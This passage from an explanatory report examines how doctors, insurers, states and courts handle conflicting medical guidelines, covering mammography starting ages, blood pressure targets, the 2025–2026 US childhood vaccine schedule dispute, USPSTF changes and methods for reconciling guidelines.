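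Two critics of wide screening, Grady and Redberg, called the results "dispiriting" in an editorial that Yee quotes. They considered the USPSTF's guidelines the most transparent and the freest of conflicts of interest, and did not understand why so few doctors trusted them most. They also suspected that the doctors who replied were not typical. But Oudsema and colleagues got similar results in another survey, in which 87.7 percent of attending physicians (those who have finished training) recommended starting screening at 40, according to AuntMinnie's *Docs lack consistency in breast cancer screening*. The doctors' advice varied most for women in their forties and women over 75, the ages on which the guideline bodies disagree.

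### Signs of change since 2024

The evidence from after the USPSTF lowered its starting age to 40 comes mainly from patients. Ohio State University's cancer center surveyed more than 1,000 women, and 44 percent believed that screening should start at 50, according to Radiology Business' *Nearly half of women surveyed still think breast cancer screening starts*. Some of these women may be confused, as the article describes them, but others may have answered 50 because their doctors follow the current American College of Physicians (ACP) guideline, which starts screening at that age. Disagreement over ages is also only one reason women miss scans. In HealthDay's *Confusion continues over age to start breast cancer screening*, women cited cost (28 percent) about as often as believing they were too young (26 percent) as a reason for putting off a mammogram.

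Truveta, a health data company, analysed the records of 985,687 women who had screening mammograms between 2018 and 2025. Women in their forties made up 29.8 percent of those screened before the USPSTF's change and 48.5 percent afterwards. Because this is a share of the women screened, it would also rise if fewer older women came. The way the analysts selected the mammograms could also have raised it. If they counted each woman once, at her first mammogram in the records, the later group would consist largely of women who had just turned 40, whatever the USPSTF advised.

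### Mammograms after the 2009 change

In 2009, the USPSTF stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of the 2009 US Preventive Services Task Force Guidelines*, used insurance claims from 2006 to 2011 to track screening among privately insured women. Two months after the change, the monthly screening rate had fallen by 1.8 per 1,000 among women in their forties, but it had not fallen among women aged 50 to 64, who were still advised to have mammograms. This is good evidence that the new advice had an effect, but the effect was small and did not last. Two years later, both groups were having slightly more mammograms than the earlier trend predicted.

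The later rise may have had nothing to do with the guideline. Four months after the USPSTF's change, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which required new insurance plans to cover yearly mammograms from age 40 without a copay, according to *Mammography Screening in a Large Health System*. A study of national rates measures only the net effect of the guideline, which gave doctors a new reason not to order the scan, and the law, which soon gave patients a new reason to accept it.

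Two later studies of the same national telephone survey differ on which women responded to the 2009 change. *Socioeconomic and Geographic Differences in Mammography Trends Following the 2009 USPSTF Policy* (Semprini, Saulsberry and Olopade, 2025) used answers from 1.6 million women and found that mammography fell among those whom the USPSTF no longer advised to have it, including a significant fall among Black women. *Trends in Mammography Use Among Women Aged 40 to 74 Years* (Al Hasan, Bennett and Toriola, 2026) used answers from 2.6 million women and found a significant fall among white women but not among Black women.

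Al Hasan and colleagues blame changes made to the survey in 2011, when its organisers started calling mobile phones and weighting the answers differently. These changes shifted the results by different amounts for different racial groups. In the raw figures, the share of women in their forties who reported a mammogram in the past two years fell from 69.9 percent in 2002 to 59.2 percent in 2022. After adjustment for the survey changes, the average fall was about half a percent per two-year survey round, which could be chance.

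Their contrast between white and Black women is weaker than it sounds, though. From 2010 to 2022 the estimate for Black women was a fall of 0.59 percent per round, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.20 percent to a rise of 0.03 percent, which barely includes no change.

Mammography also became less common among women aged 50 to 74, falling from 79.7 percent in 2010 to 77.0 percent in 2022, although the USPSTF's advice to them had not changed. Al Hasan and colleagues suggest that a change in advice for one age group can affect screening in others. Alternatively, something else, such as poorer access to care, may have lowered the numbers at every age, in which case the guideline explains less of the fall among younger women. The survey also relies on women's memories and doesn't distinguish a screening mammogram from one that a doctor ordered because of a lump.

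The USPSTF's 2016 statement is even harder to study. It repeated the 2009 advice, so there was no change to detect, and it came three months after the ACS raised its own starting age to 45.

Canada offers somewhat clearer evidence. In November 2011 its task force weakly recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. In the next three years, mammography fell from 556 to 527 per 1,000 women in Ontario and from 465 to 428 in Alberta, according to *Changes in mammography screening in Ontario and Alberta following national guideline dissemination*. The trend also turned downward among women in their fifties and sixties, whom the task force still advised to have mammograms. This may be an unwanted side effect, but some of these women may have been following a new schedule, because the task force had also lengthened their recommended interval from every one or two years to every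 two or three.

### Prescribing after the 2017 blood pressure guideline

*Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing* (Jafari, 2026) compared the drugs that 29,901 Americans took for hypertension in the five years before and the five years after the ACC/AHA lowered its target. The share of patients taking angiotensin receptor blockers rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share taking calcium channel blockers rose from 28 to 32 percent. The share taking pills that combine two drugs fell from 22 to 16 percent, although the ACC/AHA had recommended them for patients starting well above their target.

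These figures provide little evidence about whether doctors adopted the lower target. The study included only people who already had a diagnosis and were refilling prescriptions, so it can't show whether doctors started treating people with readings in the 130s. It also didn't measure blood pressure. The rise in angiotensin receptor blockers is hard to attribute to the guideline, which ranked them equally with the ACE inhibitors they seem to have partly replaced. And because the ACP and the American Academy of Family Physicians published their much looser target in the same year, any comparison of before and after 2017 mixes the effects of two conflicting guidelines.

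Many clinics appear to have kept the older blood pressure target. *Adopting Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring Among Underserved Communities (ASPIRE)*, a pilot trial, counted a patient's blood pressure as controlled at 140/90 or below, partly because 140/90 was still the common target across US health systems.

### How doctors settle on an answer

Surveys and interviews reveal more about doctors' reasons than claims data do, but they rely on self-reports, often about hypothetical cases. Siedlikowski and colleagues reviewed nine studies conducted in Canada and the US between 1999 and 2016. Those studies and a few others point to five common strategies.

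Many doctors follow their own specialty society's guidelines. In a national survey by Miller and colleagues, most family doctors, internists and gynaecologists ranked their own professional organisation among those that most influenced their cancer screening advice. Scheel and colleagues found that mammogram referrals closely tracked the referring doctor's specialty society, according to AuntMinnie's *Guidelines matter for breast screening referrals*. Relying on a society is a sensible way to save time, since it knows its members' patients, but the doctor also adopts any slant of the society's panel. A woman of 42 may then get different advice from her gynaecologist and her family doctor, with neither mentioning that the other's guideline exists.

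Clinicians also commonly rely on habit. *Clinicians’ attitudes and perceived barriers and facilitators* (Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on cancer treatment guidelines, describes how experienced clinicians seldom consult a guideline for a familiar procedure and rely instead on what they have learned from colleagues, conferences and journals. In Smith and colleagues' survey of family doctors at two Canadian teaching clinics, 27 percent of the reasons for offering mammograms to women in their forties concerned the doctor's own practice or a mentor's advice, and 18 percent concerned a guideline.

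Screening habits can persist even when guidelines advise otherwise. In 1994, 59 percent of Canadian women in their forties reported having mammograms even though the national task force advised starting at 50, according to *Making decisions about cancer screening when guidelines are unclear or conflicting*. A doctor who keeps an old habit avoids switching each time a panel changes its advice. An American doctor who kept recommending mammograms from 40 after 2009, for example, was back in line with the USPSTF by 2024. But that agreement was luck, because the doctor would have kept the habit even if the evidence had turned against it.

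When guidelines conflict, doctors also tend to choose the one that calls for more intervention. In a further paper from the 2016 survey, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that doctors who had difficulty reconciling the guidelines were much more likely to recommend mammograms to women aged 45 to 49. The doctors' reasons included fear of missing a lethal cancer, fear of a lawsuit and the regret they expected to feel. Pollack, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Physicians' Experiences With Members of Their Social Network*, asked the same doctors about patients, friends and relatives with breast cancer. Those who knew someone who had gone unscreened and had a poor prognosis were also more likely to recommend routine screening, according to AJMC's *How Physicians Handle Differing Guidelines on Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2017).

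*Perceived guideline clarity impacts guideline-concordant care for breast cancer screening in women* (Nadler, Corrado and colleagues, 2023) quotes an Ontario doctor expressing this fear: "I hope they don't develop breast cancer at forty five". Such experience is one-sided, because doctors remember patients whose cancer a scan would have caught, but nobody can identify the patients who had surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Those patients may well be grateful for the scan.

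Some clinics adopt a local protocol to try to take the choice away from individual doctors. Cook, Pencille and colleagues (2018), in *Practice variation and practice guidelines*, surveyed 250 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic and two of its community sites. Of the 153 who answered the later questions, 76 percent said that clear institution-wide standards would help them practise more alike, and 88 percent said that more time would. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants favoured institutional standards much more than physicians did. These are the opinions of volunteers at one organisation, and 59 percent of those invited did not take part, some because the survey closed early.

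A protocol works only if the staff know about it. *Breast Cancer Screening Practices in a Tertiary Care Center* reports that only 54.9 percent of doctors surveyed at a hospital in Qatar knew about the breast screening platform in their electronic records, and that they were divided among several age ranges for screening. Even with a protocol, somebody has to choose a guideline, and patients rarely learn who chose it or why.

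The remaining strategy is to leave the decision to the patient. In a 1999 survey of Canadian family doctors, 88.1 percent said they would order a screening test they did not usually recommend if the patient insisted on it, and 89.6 percent would do so if the specialists they worked with recommended it. About 30 percent would order the test if that took less time than talking the patient out of it. Doctors who thought mammograms for women in their forties unnecessary, or considered the guidelines unclear, were three times as likely to order one if the patient expected it. Yet 81 percent of clinicians at the Mayo Clinic agreed that clinicians should resist requests that lack solid evidence of benefit.

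Nadler and colleagues interviewed 18 Ontario family doctors and found "deferral to patient preference", by which they mean referring a woman for a mammogram without a full discussion of its benefits and harms, rather than simply respecting her wishes. It happened most when the doctor knew little about the harms or regretted an earlier case. Many of the doctors could not tell what they were supposed to do under the Canadian guideline, which one summed up as "just do whatever you have to do". The interviewer was a breast oncologist, which may have made some doctors readier to defend screening, and a sample of 18 doctors from one region cannot show how common this pattern is.

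Deferring to the patient also favours those who already know what to ask for. *Primary care provider perspectives on screening mammography in older women* (Oshima, Tait and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with ten North Carolina clinicians about patients aged 75 and over, for whom the USPSTF makes no recommendation. One clinician discussed screening only if the patient brought it up. Half said some patients were more likely to do so, including better-educated women and those who had looked into screening themselves. Four said that patient satisfaction scores, which affect how employers judge them, made them reluctant to argue with a woman who wanted to continue screening.

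### What changing and conflicting advice does to patients

Many patients cannot react to conflicting advice because they never hear about it. *Awareness of the 2009 US Preventive Services Task Force recommended changes* found that most women aged 40 and over were unaware of the USPSTF's 2009 change, even after wide press coverage. Most of those who knew about it disliked it.

Parmet, Yoder and colleagues, in *Women’s screening preferences shift after being informed*, showed 301 women in their forties an online decision aid, a plain summary of the benefits and harms of each option. The aid included the USPSTF's earlier advice that women their age should decide individually. The researchers then told the women about the 2024 recommendation to start at 40. According to the title, their preferences shifted after they learned of it. The researchers also asked what information women should receive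 before screening, according to AuntMinnie's *USPSTF guidelines lead to shifted views on breast cancer screening*.

The result suggests that a guideline body's recommendation influences women beyond the facts about benefit and harm. But the study had no comparison group, and every woman saw the same material in the same order, so some of the shift may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. The women also learned that one body had changed its recommendation, not that two bodies currently disagree. A direct test of how disagreement affects confusion and trust would randomly assign some women to read one body's advice and others to read two conflicting recommendations.

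### Does talking it through work?

Guideline bodies often respond to uncertainty by recommending shared decision-making. There is evidence that information about benefits and harms matters to patients. A 2024 national survey gave a decision aid to 495 women aged 39 to 49 with no known BRCA mutation, and afterwards more than a third preferred to delay screening (Hall, 2024, *Delaying Mammography Screening?*). These women had a lower risk of breast cancer than those who wanted a mammogram at their current age (Applied Radiology, 2024, *Women in 40s May Delay Mammography When Informed About Benefits, Harms*). This is reassuring, because women at lower risk have less to gain from screening.

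The survey recorded what women preferred, however, not whether they later had a mammogram. Reading a written aid at home also differs from spending a few minutes with a doctor. DuBenske and colleagues compared the two sides of that conversation at a US academic health center. Physicians said they briefly covered the possible outcomes of screening, but women in the study's focus groups recalled hearing little or nothing about them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 55 percent of doctors said they discussed risks and benefits and let the patient decide when to start. If doctors overestimate how much they explain, the real figure is lower.

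Doctors mention lack of time more than any other obstacle. All ten clinicians in Oshima's study named it, and one had 20 minutes for older patients with many other problems to discuss. Six of the ten wanted a handout on the guidelines to give to patients. Quebec family doctors in a study by Kiyang and colleagues also said that decision aids would help them most in supporting an informed choice.

None of this shows that shared decision-making improves health. For women in their forties deciding about mammograms, no trial of realistic size could show this, because the choice changes their risk of dying from breast cancer by about one in 1,000. A fairer test is whether each woman understands the choice and gets the care she wants, but there is only weak evidence that ordinary visits achieve this.

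### A procedure for the conversation

The steps below use the example of a woman of 42 who asks whether she should have a mammogram.

1. Check that the conflicting recommendations apply to her. They are for women at average risk, and several of Nadler's doctors did not realise that they should assess risk first. Some confused the criteria for genetic testing with those for screening, and assumed that a woman who didn't qualify for the first didn't qualify for the second.

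2. Tell her that guideline bodies disagree. A doctor might say: "Some expert groups advise starting now, and others say it's reasonable to wait until 50." She may hear about the other advice anyway, and it is better for her to hear it from her doctor. If the doctor follows one body, this is the moment to name it. An editorial on Pollack's study urged doctors to acknowledge how their own beliefs affect the choice and to be ready to discuss the guidelines of the society they trust most.

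3. Give the reason in one sentence. For mammograms, it could be: "They're looking at much the same studies, but they disagree about how much the false alarms matter." For a blood pressure target, the sentence might be about whether the reading in this clinic is comparable with the readings in the trials.

4. Give absolute numbers, all out of the same total. Of 1,000 women who start at 40 instead of 50, about one more avoids dying of breast cancer, about 500 more false alarms occur, and about two more women have treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The doctor should add that these figures come from computer models and are uncertain.

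5. Ask what matters to her, and wait for the answer. "Do you want it?" invites a quick yes. A more useful question is how she would feel about being called back for more tests that turn out to be unnecessary, compared with finding out later that an earlier scan might have caught a cancer. One of Oshima's clinicians asks older patients whether they would want a biopsy, surgery or chemotherapy if the scan found something. If the patient would refuse all of them, the scan has little purpose.

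6. If she asks what the doctor would do, answer her. Many patients do ask, as one of Nadler's doctors pointed out, and declining to answer leaves a worried person alone with the numbers. The doctor can make a recommendation based on what she has just said and make it clear that the other choice is also reasonable.

7. Record what she heard, what she chose and why. A note that says only "declined mammogram" will not tell the next doctor whether she understood the choice. If she decides to wait, the note should include a date for raising it again. For this woman, 45 is a natural one, because the American Cancer Society's advice changes from an option to a recommendation at that age.

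## When insurers, employers and the law favour one body

A doctor weighing two conflicting recommendations may find that an insurer, employer or state has already chosen between them. A health plan may pay for only one schedule, an employer may tie bonuses to one threshold, or a state may let pharmacists give only the vaccines on one list. These rules often decide what care the patient gets, but they do not show which guideline body read the evidence better.

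### Free coverage and the USPSTF's grades

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health plans in the US to cover, without a copay, any service that the USPSTF grades A or B. Plans have at least a year to comply after a new grade. The requirement doesn't apply to services graded C, so the panel's judgment that a net benefit is small rather than moderate can also determine whether a patient gets a bill.

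Congress made an exception for mammograms. The act required insurers to follow the USPSTF's most current breast screening recommendations "other than those issued in or around November 2009", which had raised the starting age to 50. This kept the 2002 advice, which started at 40, in force. Congress later passed further laws to stop the panel's 2016 advice from taking effect. Insurers therefore had to follow a recommendation that the panel itself had replaced for about 14 years.

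Separate federal guidelines on women's preventive care, adopted by the Health Resources and Services Administration, also require most plans to cover mammograms from age 40, as often as yearly. A woman of 42 can therefore get yearly mammograms free, as the American College of Radiology recommends, although the USPSTF advises one every two years. Her doctor does not have to order them yearly, so the two of them still have to decide which recommendation to follow.

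In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the USPSTF's role from Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned Texas business that objected to paying for HIV prevention drugs. The company argued that the panel's members have so much power over insurers that the Constitution requires the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. The court rejected this argument by six votes to three on 27 June, in Kennedy v. Braidwood Management. The majority reasoned that the health secretary already supervises the members, because the secretary can dismiss them at will and can block a recommendation before it binds insurers. The ruling preserved free coverage by confirming that the secretary, a political appointee, has this control over the panel.

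### Performance measures and the 140/90 threshold

For blood pressure targets, performance measures matter more than coverage rules, because insurers pay for the drugs whichever target a doctor uses. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a US nonprofit, publishes measures that insurers use to rate medical groups and Medicare uses to rate private plans. Highly rated plans receive bonuses, and many pass some of the money on to doctors.

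NCQA's long-standing blood pressure measure is the share of patients aged 18 to 85 with hypertension whose last reading of the year was below 140/90. For several years from 2015, it allowed readings up to 150/90 in people aged 60 and over without diabetes, in line with a US panel's 2014 guideline. It then returned to 140/90 for everyone and kept that threshold after the ACC/AHA lowered its target to below 130/80.

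A patient at 136/78 already counts as a success under this measure, so a doctor who follows the ACC/AHA and adds a drug earns nothing extra. An 83-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 146 counts as a failure, although the European Society of Hypertension would consider him at target. Because the measure uses a single cutoff, lowering one patient from 142 to 138 improves the score, while lowering another from 180 to 150 does not, though the second patient benefits far more. If staff take several readings on the last day of measurement, the measure uses the lowest, whereas the trials behind the targets used averages.

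After the USPSTF changed its advice in 2024, NCQA extended its breast screening measure, which had covered women from 50 to 74, to women in their forties. A doctor who follows the American College of Physicians and helps a woman of 44 reach an informed decision to wait will therefore lose a point, because the measure counts scans, and a considered refusal counts the same as a forgotten appointment.

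### What a court makes of two respectable guidelines

Doctors also worry that a patient who comes to harm under one guideline will sue and cite the other. In most US states, courts compare the doctor's care with what competent doctors in the same specialty customarily do. Expert witnesses testify about that custom and can cite a guideline in support, but a guideline does not settle the case by itself.

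When competent doctors treat the same condition differently, courts generally accept either approach. In Jones v. Chidester (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court protected doctors who choose a treatment that "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" advocate. English courts have applied a similar test since Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), and the House of Lords added in 1997 that the professional opinion must withstand logical analysis. A doctor who followed the USPSTF, the American College of Physicians or the heart societies would easily pass these tests, provided the patient belongs to the population the guideline covers.

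Following professional custom does not always protect doctors from liability. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her twenties and early thirties for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court thought the test was so cheap and harmless that custom was no excuse. Few courts have followed the decision, but it concerned the age at which to screen patients, which guideline bodies also dispute.

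Local custom can also count for more than national advice in court. In *Winners and Losers* (2004), Merenstein, a US family doctor, described being sued after he discussed the pros and cons of a PSA test with a 53-year-old man. The man was not tested and was later found to have incurable prostate cancer. National guidelines supported the discussion, but the plaintiff's lawyers brought in local doctors who testified that they ordered the test without one. The jury cleared Merenstein but found the residency programme that had trained him liable for $1 million.

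One lawsuit cannot show how juries usually decide, and the law has since moved somewhat towards guidelines. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new statement of malpractice law that relies less on customary practice and gives more weight to evidence-based guidelines. Doctors who fear being sued still have reason to follow whichever body advises more testing, because hardly any patient can sue over overdiagnosis.

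Following a respectable guideline does not excuse a doctor from explaining the alternative. About half of US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and a woman of 42 might well want to know that another body advises something different. Doctors can best defend themselves by keeping a note of that conversation.

### The childhood vaccine schedule since 2025

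Until 2025, US rules on childhood vaccines depended on a single schedule, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published on the advice of a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026) reports that states had typically relied on these recommendations. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee and appointed others. In September the new committee left Covid-19 vaccination to individual decisions, and in December it did the same for the hepatitis B dose at birth if the mother tests negative for the virus.

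On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director went further and approved a schedule that federal officials had written without ACIP. President Trump had asked the month before for a comparison with other developed countries' schedules. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the schedule. The new schedule kept every vaccine but stopped recommending several for all children. It also cut the HPV vaccine from two or three doses to one.

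The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for US children's doctors, now maintains its own schedule. Twelve medical and health organisations endorse it, according to Parker (2026) in *WashU Expert*. The table shows the main differences, including those in a later executive order.

| Vaccine | CDC schedule before June 2025 | CDC schedule of January 2026 | Executive order of August 2026 | AAP 2026 |
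|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | All children | High-risk children; others by shared decision | Same as January | All children |
| Hepatitis B | All children, from birth | High-risk children; others by shared decision | Same as January | All children |
| Meningococcal ACWY | All adolescents | High-risk children; others by shared decision | Same as January | All adolescents |
| Rotavirus | All infants | Shared decision | Shared decision | All infants |
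| Influenza | All children | Shared decision | Shared decision | All children |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | All children, combined shot | All children | All children, as three separate shots once available | All children, combined shot |

*The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, counts the January change as a fall from 17 diseases to 11, while News From The States reports a fall from 13 vaccines to 7. Both are right, because two of the remaining vaccines protect against three diseases each.

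The officials behind the January schedule argued that the US recommended more vaccines than its peers, and that giving parents more say would restore trust. They sorted vaccines by whether 20 other developed countries recommended them for all children. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not explain how they chose those countries, and that a country's schedule normally reflects its disease rates and how its health system works. Regional differences can justify different advice, as with antibiotics for sore throats in Australia. The officials would have needed to show that American children face the same risks as Danish ones, whereas ACIP used to work from American data.

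For most of the vaccines in the table, the dispute is again about the default. Parents who want the rotavirus vaccine for their baby can get it under any of these schedules. If they have no view, a paediatrician following the AAP recommends it, while one following the January schedule discusses it with them and waits for their decision.

### What the courts have decided

The AAP and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 US District Judge Brian Murphy in Massachusetts ruled for them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory panels to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy's choice of ACIP members did not comply. He suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. The CDC's schedule went back to its May 2025 version.

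The government appealed only the part of the order about the 13 appointees, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron of the First Circuit said that the order did not explain the legal basis for blocking them. The appeal was apparently still undecided at the start of December. ACIP did not meet between the March ruling and the hearing, and cancelled two meetings. The government argued that any new members Kennedy named might also be blocked.

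Trump tried to get around the delay with an executive order on 10 August, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, asks for separate visits for each vaccine where possible and advises states to review their school requirements. It does not change the CDC's schedule because, as the health journalists' association AHCJ (2026) explains, the law permits no changes until there is a lawfully constituted ACIP.

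At the end of 2026, the CDC schedule with legal force is the old one, which is much closer to the AAP's than to the president's. A paediatrician who follows the AAP is therefore mostly following the CDC too, though parents who have read about the executive order will reasonably think otherwise. This could change quickly if the First Circuit restores the appointees or Kennedy forms a new committee that can vote. In September, a federal judge in California let a coalition of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

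### How states, insurers and pharmacies chose

By 4 May 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia relied on a source other than the CDC and ACIP for at least some childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Of these 30 jurisdictions, 27 did so for all childhood vaccines. All 25 jurisdictions with a Democratic governor or mayor had moved away from the CDC at least in part, compared with five of the 26 states with Republican governors. Virginia changed its position in February, after a Democrat had replaced a Republican as governor, which suggests that states were not judging the evidence alone.

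States set school entry requirements in their own laws and regulations, and no federal agency can impose them, so these recommendations do not automatically change the requirements.

Insurers have mostly kept paying for vaccines. Federal law requires most private plans to cover whatever ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts, and KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* explains that this includes vaccines recommended through shared decision-making. A C grade from the USPSTF also leaves the choice to individual circumstances, but it doesn't require insurers to cover the service. The same kind of advice can therefore make a vaccine free but not a screening test, purely because of how Congress wrote each rule.

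Coverage is at risk when a recommendation is withdrawn. In September 2025 ACIP stopped recommending the shot that combines chickenpox with measles, mumps and rubella, and insurers did not have to cover it until Murphy set the vote aside. States can only partly fill such gaps because they cannot regulate the health plans of employers that insure their own staff. Those plans cover 67 percent of people with insurance through work.

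AHIP, the insurers' trade association, voluntarily promised in 2025 to keep covering every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of 1 September 2025, and at the end of May 2026 it extended its commitment on routine vaccines through 2027, according to Recamara in *US insurers back vaccines through 2027*. Without the fixed date, the promise would cover fewer vaccines whenever ACIP shortened its list. Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies also made a voluntary promise of coverage through 2027, but it is subject to "customer requirements", so an employer could decide differently.

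Pharmacies had less choice, because some states let pharmacists give only vaccines that ACIP or the CDC recommends. In late August 2025, before ACIP had voted on that season's Covid-19 vaccine, the pharmacy chain CVS did not offer it in a few states and required a prescription in others. Several states then rewrote their rules. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board, for example, voted in September 2025 to let pharmacists also follow the AAP, the American Academy of Family Physicians or the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Customers' access differed between states because the rules named different bodies, although the vaccines and the evidence were the same.

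### What paediatricians report doing

Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* that some paediatricians are directing families away from the CDC's website to other sources, including their own practices' sites. At one practice in Amherst, Massachusetts, a paediatrician gave a mother information about vaccines at her one-year-old's check-up, and the mother accepted the ones the doctor recommended. Such accounts come mainly from doctors who object to the federal changes, and they can't show how many paediatricians have switched sources or how many parents now refuse vaccines.

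The AAP's advice may also be easier to follow. It favours combined vaccines, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Layden, a former CDC official whom Parker interviewed, supports letting parents space out vaccines if they want to, but thinks requiring separate visits would mean more time off work and extra expense for many families. Families may also miss some of the additional visits.

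### Why the USPSTF stopped meeting, and who now sits on it

ACIP stopped meeting after a court blocked its members, while the USPSTF stopped because the health department cancelled its meetings. In July 2025, less than two weeks after the Supreme Court had confirmed the secretary's powers, the department called off the panel's next session without giving a reason, and it later cancelled others. Kennedy dismissed the panel's two vice chairs in the spring of 2026 and named eight new members nearly four months later, according to *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (Gleeson, 2026). The most likely explanation for the gap is that Kennedy did not want the old panel to issue more recommendations, though the department has not said so.

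The panel met on 19 and 20 November 2026, twenty months after its last session on recommendations. Nobody lost coverage because of the gap, since existing grades stay in force until the panel replaces them, but people waiting for new recommendations had to wait longer. The panel had published its draft on cervical cancer screening in December 2024, and a draft on vitamin D and calcium from the same year was still not on the November agenda.

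AcademyHealth reports that the panel's chair is now a specialist in blood diseases and cancer, and that the new members also include cardiologists, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist. Given what Norris and colleagues found among mammography panels, a panel with more specialists may be more likely to recommend tests, but one radiologist among sixteen members is weak grounds for a prediction.

Its handling of conflicts of interest has also changed. The department used to ask candidates to sell investments that created a conflict, but all sixteen members now serve under waivers, according to documents obtained by the news outlet STAT. Several members sat out decisions at the November meeting, and a former chair said this was rare under the old standards. The head of the agency that supports the panel said it would not publish members' financial conflicts of interest.

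On the second day, the agency's staff gave two hours to three outside experts who favoured more screening. All three had disclosed advisory roles with drug companies, and no systematic review accompanied their talks. Several panel members objected beforehand, and the department replied that the talks do not influence the panel's topics or decisions. Members pressed the speakers on whether screening helps people at ordinary risk, and the speakers acknowledged that the evidence was limited. It will matter more whether the panel commissions an independent review of these topics before it grades them.

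### The case for tying rules to one body, and against

The best argument for naming one body in a rule is that everyone can find out what the rule requires. An insurer, an employer and a patient in any state can look up a USPSTF grade and get the same answer. Naming one body in a federal rule also makes coverage more equal, because only a federal rule reaches employers that insure their own staff. If each insurer could pick a guideline, some would pick the cheapest, and the patients least able to pay would get the fewest tests. Professional societies are not obviously safer choices. The AAP accepts donations from vaccine makers, as Kennedy pointed out in 2025, and its members earn money by giving vaccines.

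The argument against favouring one body is that a single decision can then change the rules for the whole country. When Kennedy replaced ACIP's members, the replacements gained power over insurers, federal vaccine programmes and many pharmacists at once, although no legislature had voted on this. Replacing the leaders of the AAP would not have had that effect. The court's remedy had a similar weakness, since blocking 13 people left nobody able to update the list. Legal consequences also put pressure on the panel. Because an A or B grade from the USPSTF triggers coverage, the USPSTF leaves cost out of its grades, and companies that sell tests have a reason to lobby for an A or B.

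Some rules already avoid part of the problem. AHIP's promise refers to a dated list, which a new panel cannot shrink, but the list will go out of date. When Congress did something similar for mammograms, insurers ended up bound to advice from 2002. Pennsylvania's rule names several bodies, so a vaccine stays available if any one of them supports it, but this favours whichever body recommends the most. That bias is reasonable in a rule about access, because patients can still refuse, but it is a poor fit for a performance measure that penalises doctors when they do.

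A federal minimum that states and insurers can add to but not cut seems the best of these arrangements. It worked fairly well in 2026, when most children's vaccines remained free despite the fight over the schedule. But it relied on a court order, which an appeal could partly undo, and on voluntary promises that end in 2027.

### A checklist for the practitioner

1. Find out which rule binds you. It may come from the patient's health plan, your employer, your state's law or your licence, and they may name different guideline bodies.
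2. Check which version is in force today. In December 2026 the CDC schedule with legal effect is not the one its acting director approved in January.
3. Work out what the rule does. Some rules only pay for care, some affect your income or rating, and a few forbid you to act. A rule that pays for a yearly mammogram does not require you to order one.
4. Decide what care you think right for this patient before you look at the bonus or the bill.
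5. If the rule allows that care, give it, and add the guideline you followed to your note of the conversation.
6. If the rule stands in the way, look for an exception. A doctor's prescription may allow what a pharmacist cannot do alone, a health plan may have an appeal process, and a performance measure may exclude very frail patients. If none applies, tell the patient what the care would cost and where else it is available.

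## How guideline bodies reconcile their recommendations

A rule that names one guideline body settles whose advice counts, but the bodies still disagree. They can reduce the disagreement themselves in four main ways, which differ in how much of the work they share.

| Method | What the bodies share | What each body still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint panel | The evidence review, the vote and the text | Whether to endorse the result |
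| Shared evidence review | The review of the studies | Its own recommendations |
| Adaptation | A guideline that another body has already written | Which recommendations to keep, change or add |
| Harmonisation | A combined set of recommendations taken from each body's guideline | Its own full guideline |

### Joint panels and shared evidence reviews

In a joint panel, several societies appoint members to one committee, which writes one guideline for all of them. From 1977 to 2003, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored seven Joint National Committees, which wrote consensus guidelines on blood pressure for every specialty (Lin 2022, *AAFP Publishes Practice Guideline With Blood Pressure Targets for Adults With Hypertension*). The seventh committee's advice stood for a decade, so American doctors had one main national guideline on blood pressure for more than 35 years.

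Bodies that want to give their own advice can still share the evidence review, which is one of the most expensive parts of a guideline. For example, the American College of Rheumatology gave its reviews and data files on rheumatoid arthritis to a panel of mostly Middle Eastern specialists (Darzi, Harfouche and colleagues, 2017, *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*). The panel chose eight questions about early disease, and its staff added five new trials and local information on costs. The work took six months, with one part-time coordinator throughout and a part-time assistant for the second half.

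Five of the eight recommendations went from strong to conditional. Cost was a reason in all five and the effect on health inequality was a reason in four, so most of the change came from local conditions rather than a different view of the drugs. The panel also lowered the certainty of evidence for three recommendations to very low, in one case from moderate. New trials usually make an estimate more precise, so the panel probably judged some of the old evidence more strictly than the Americans had.

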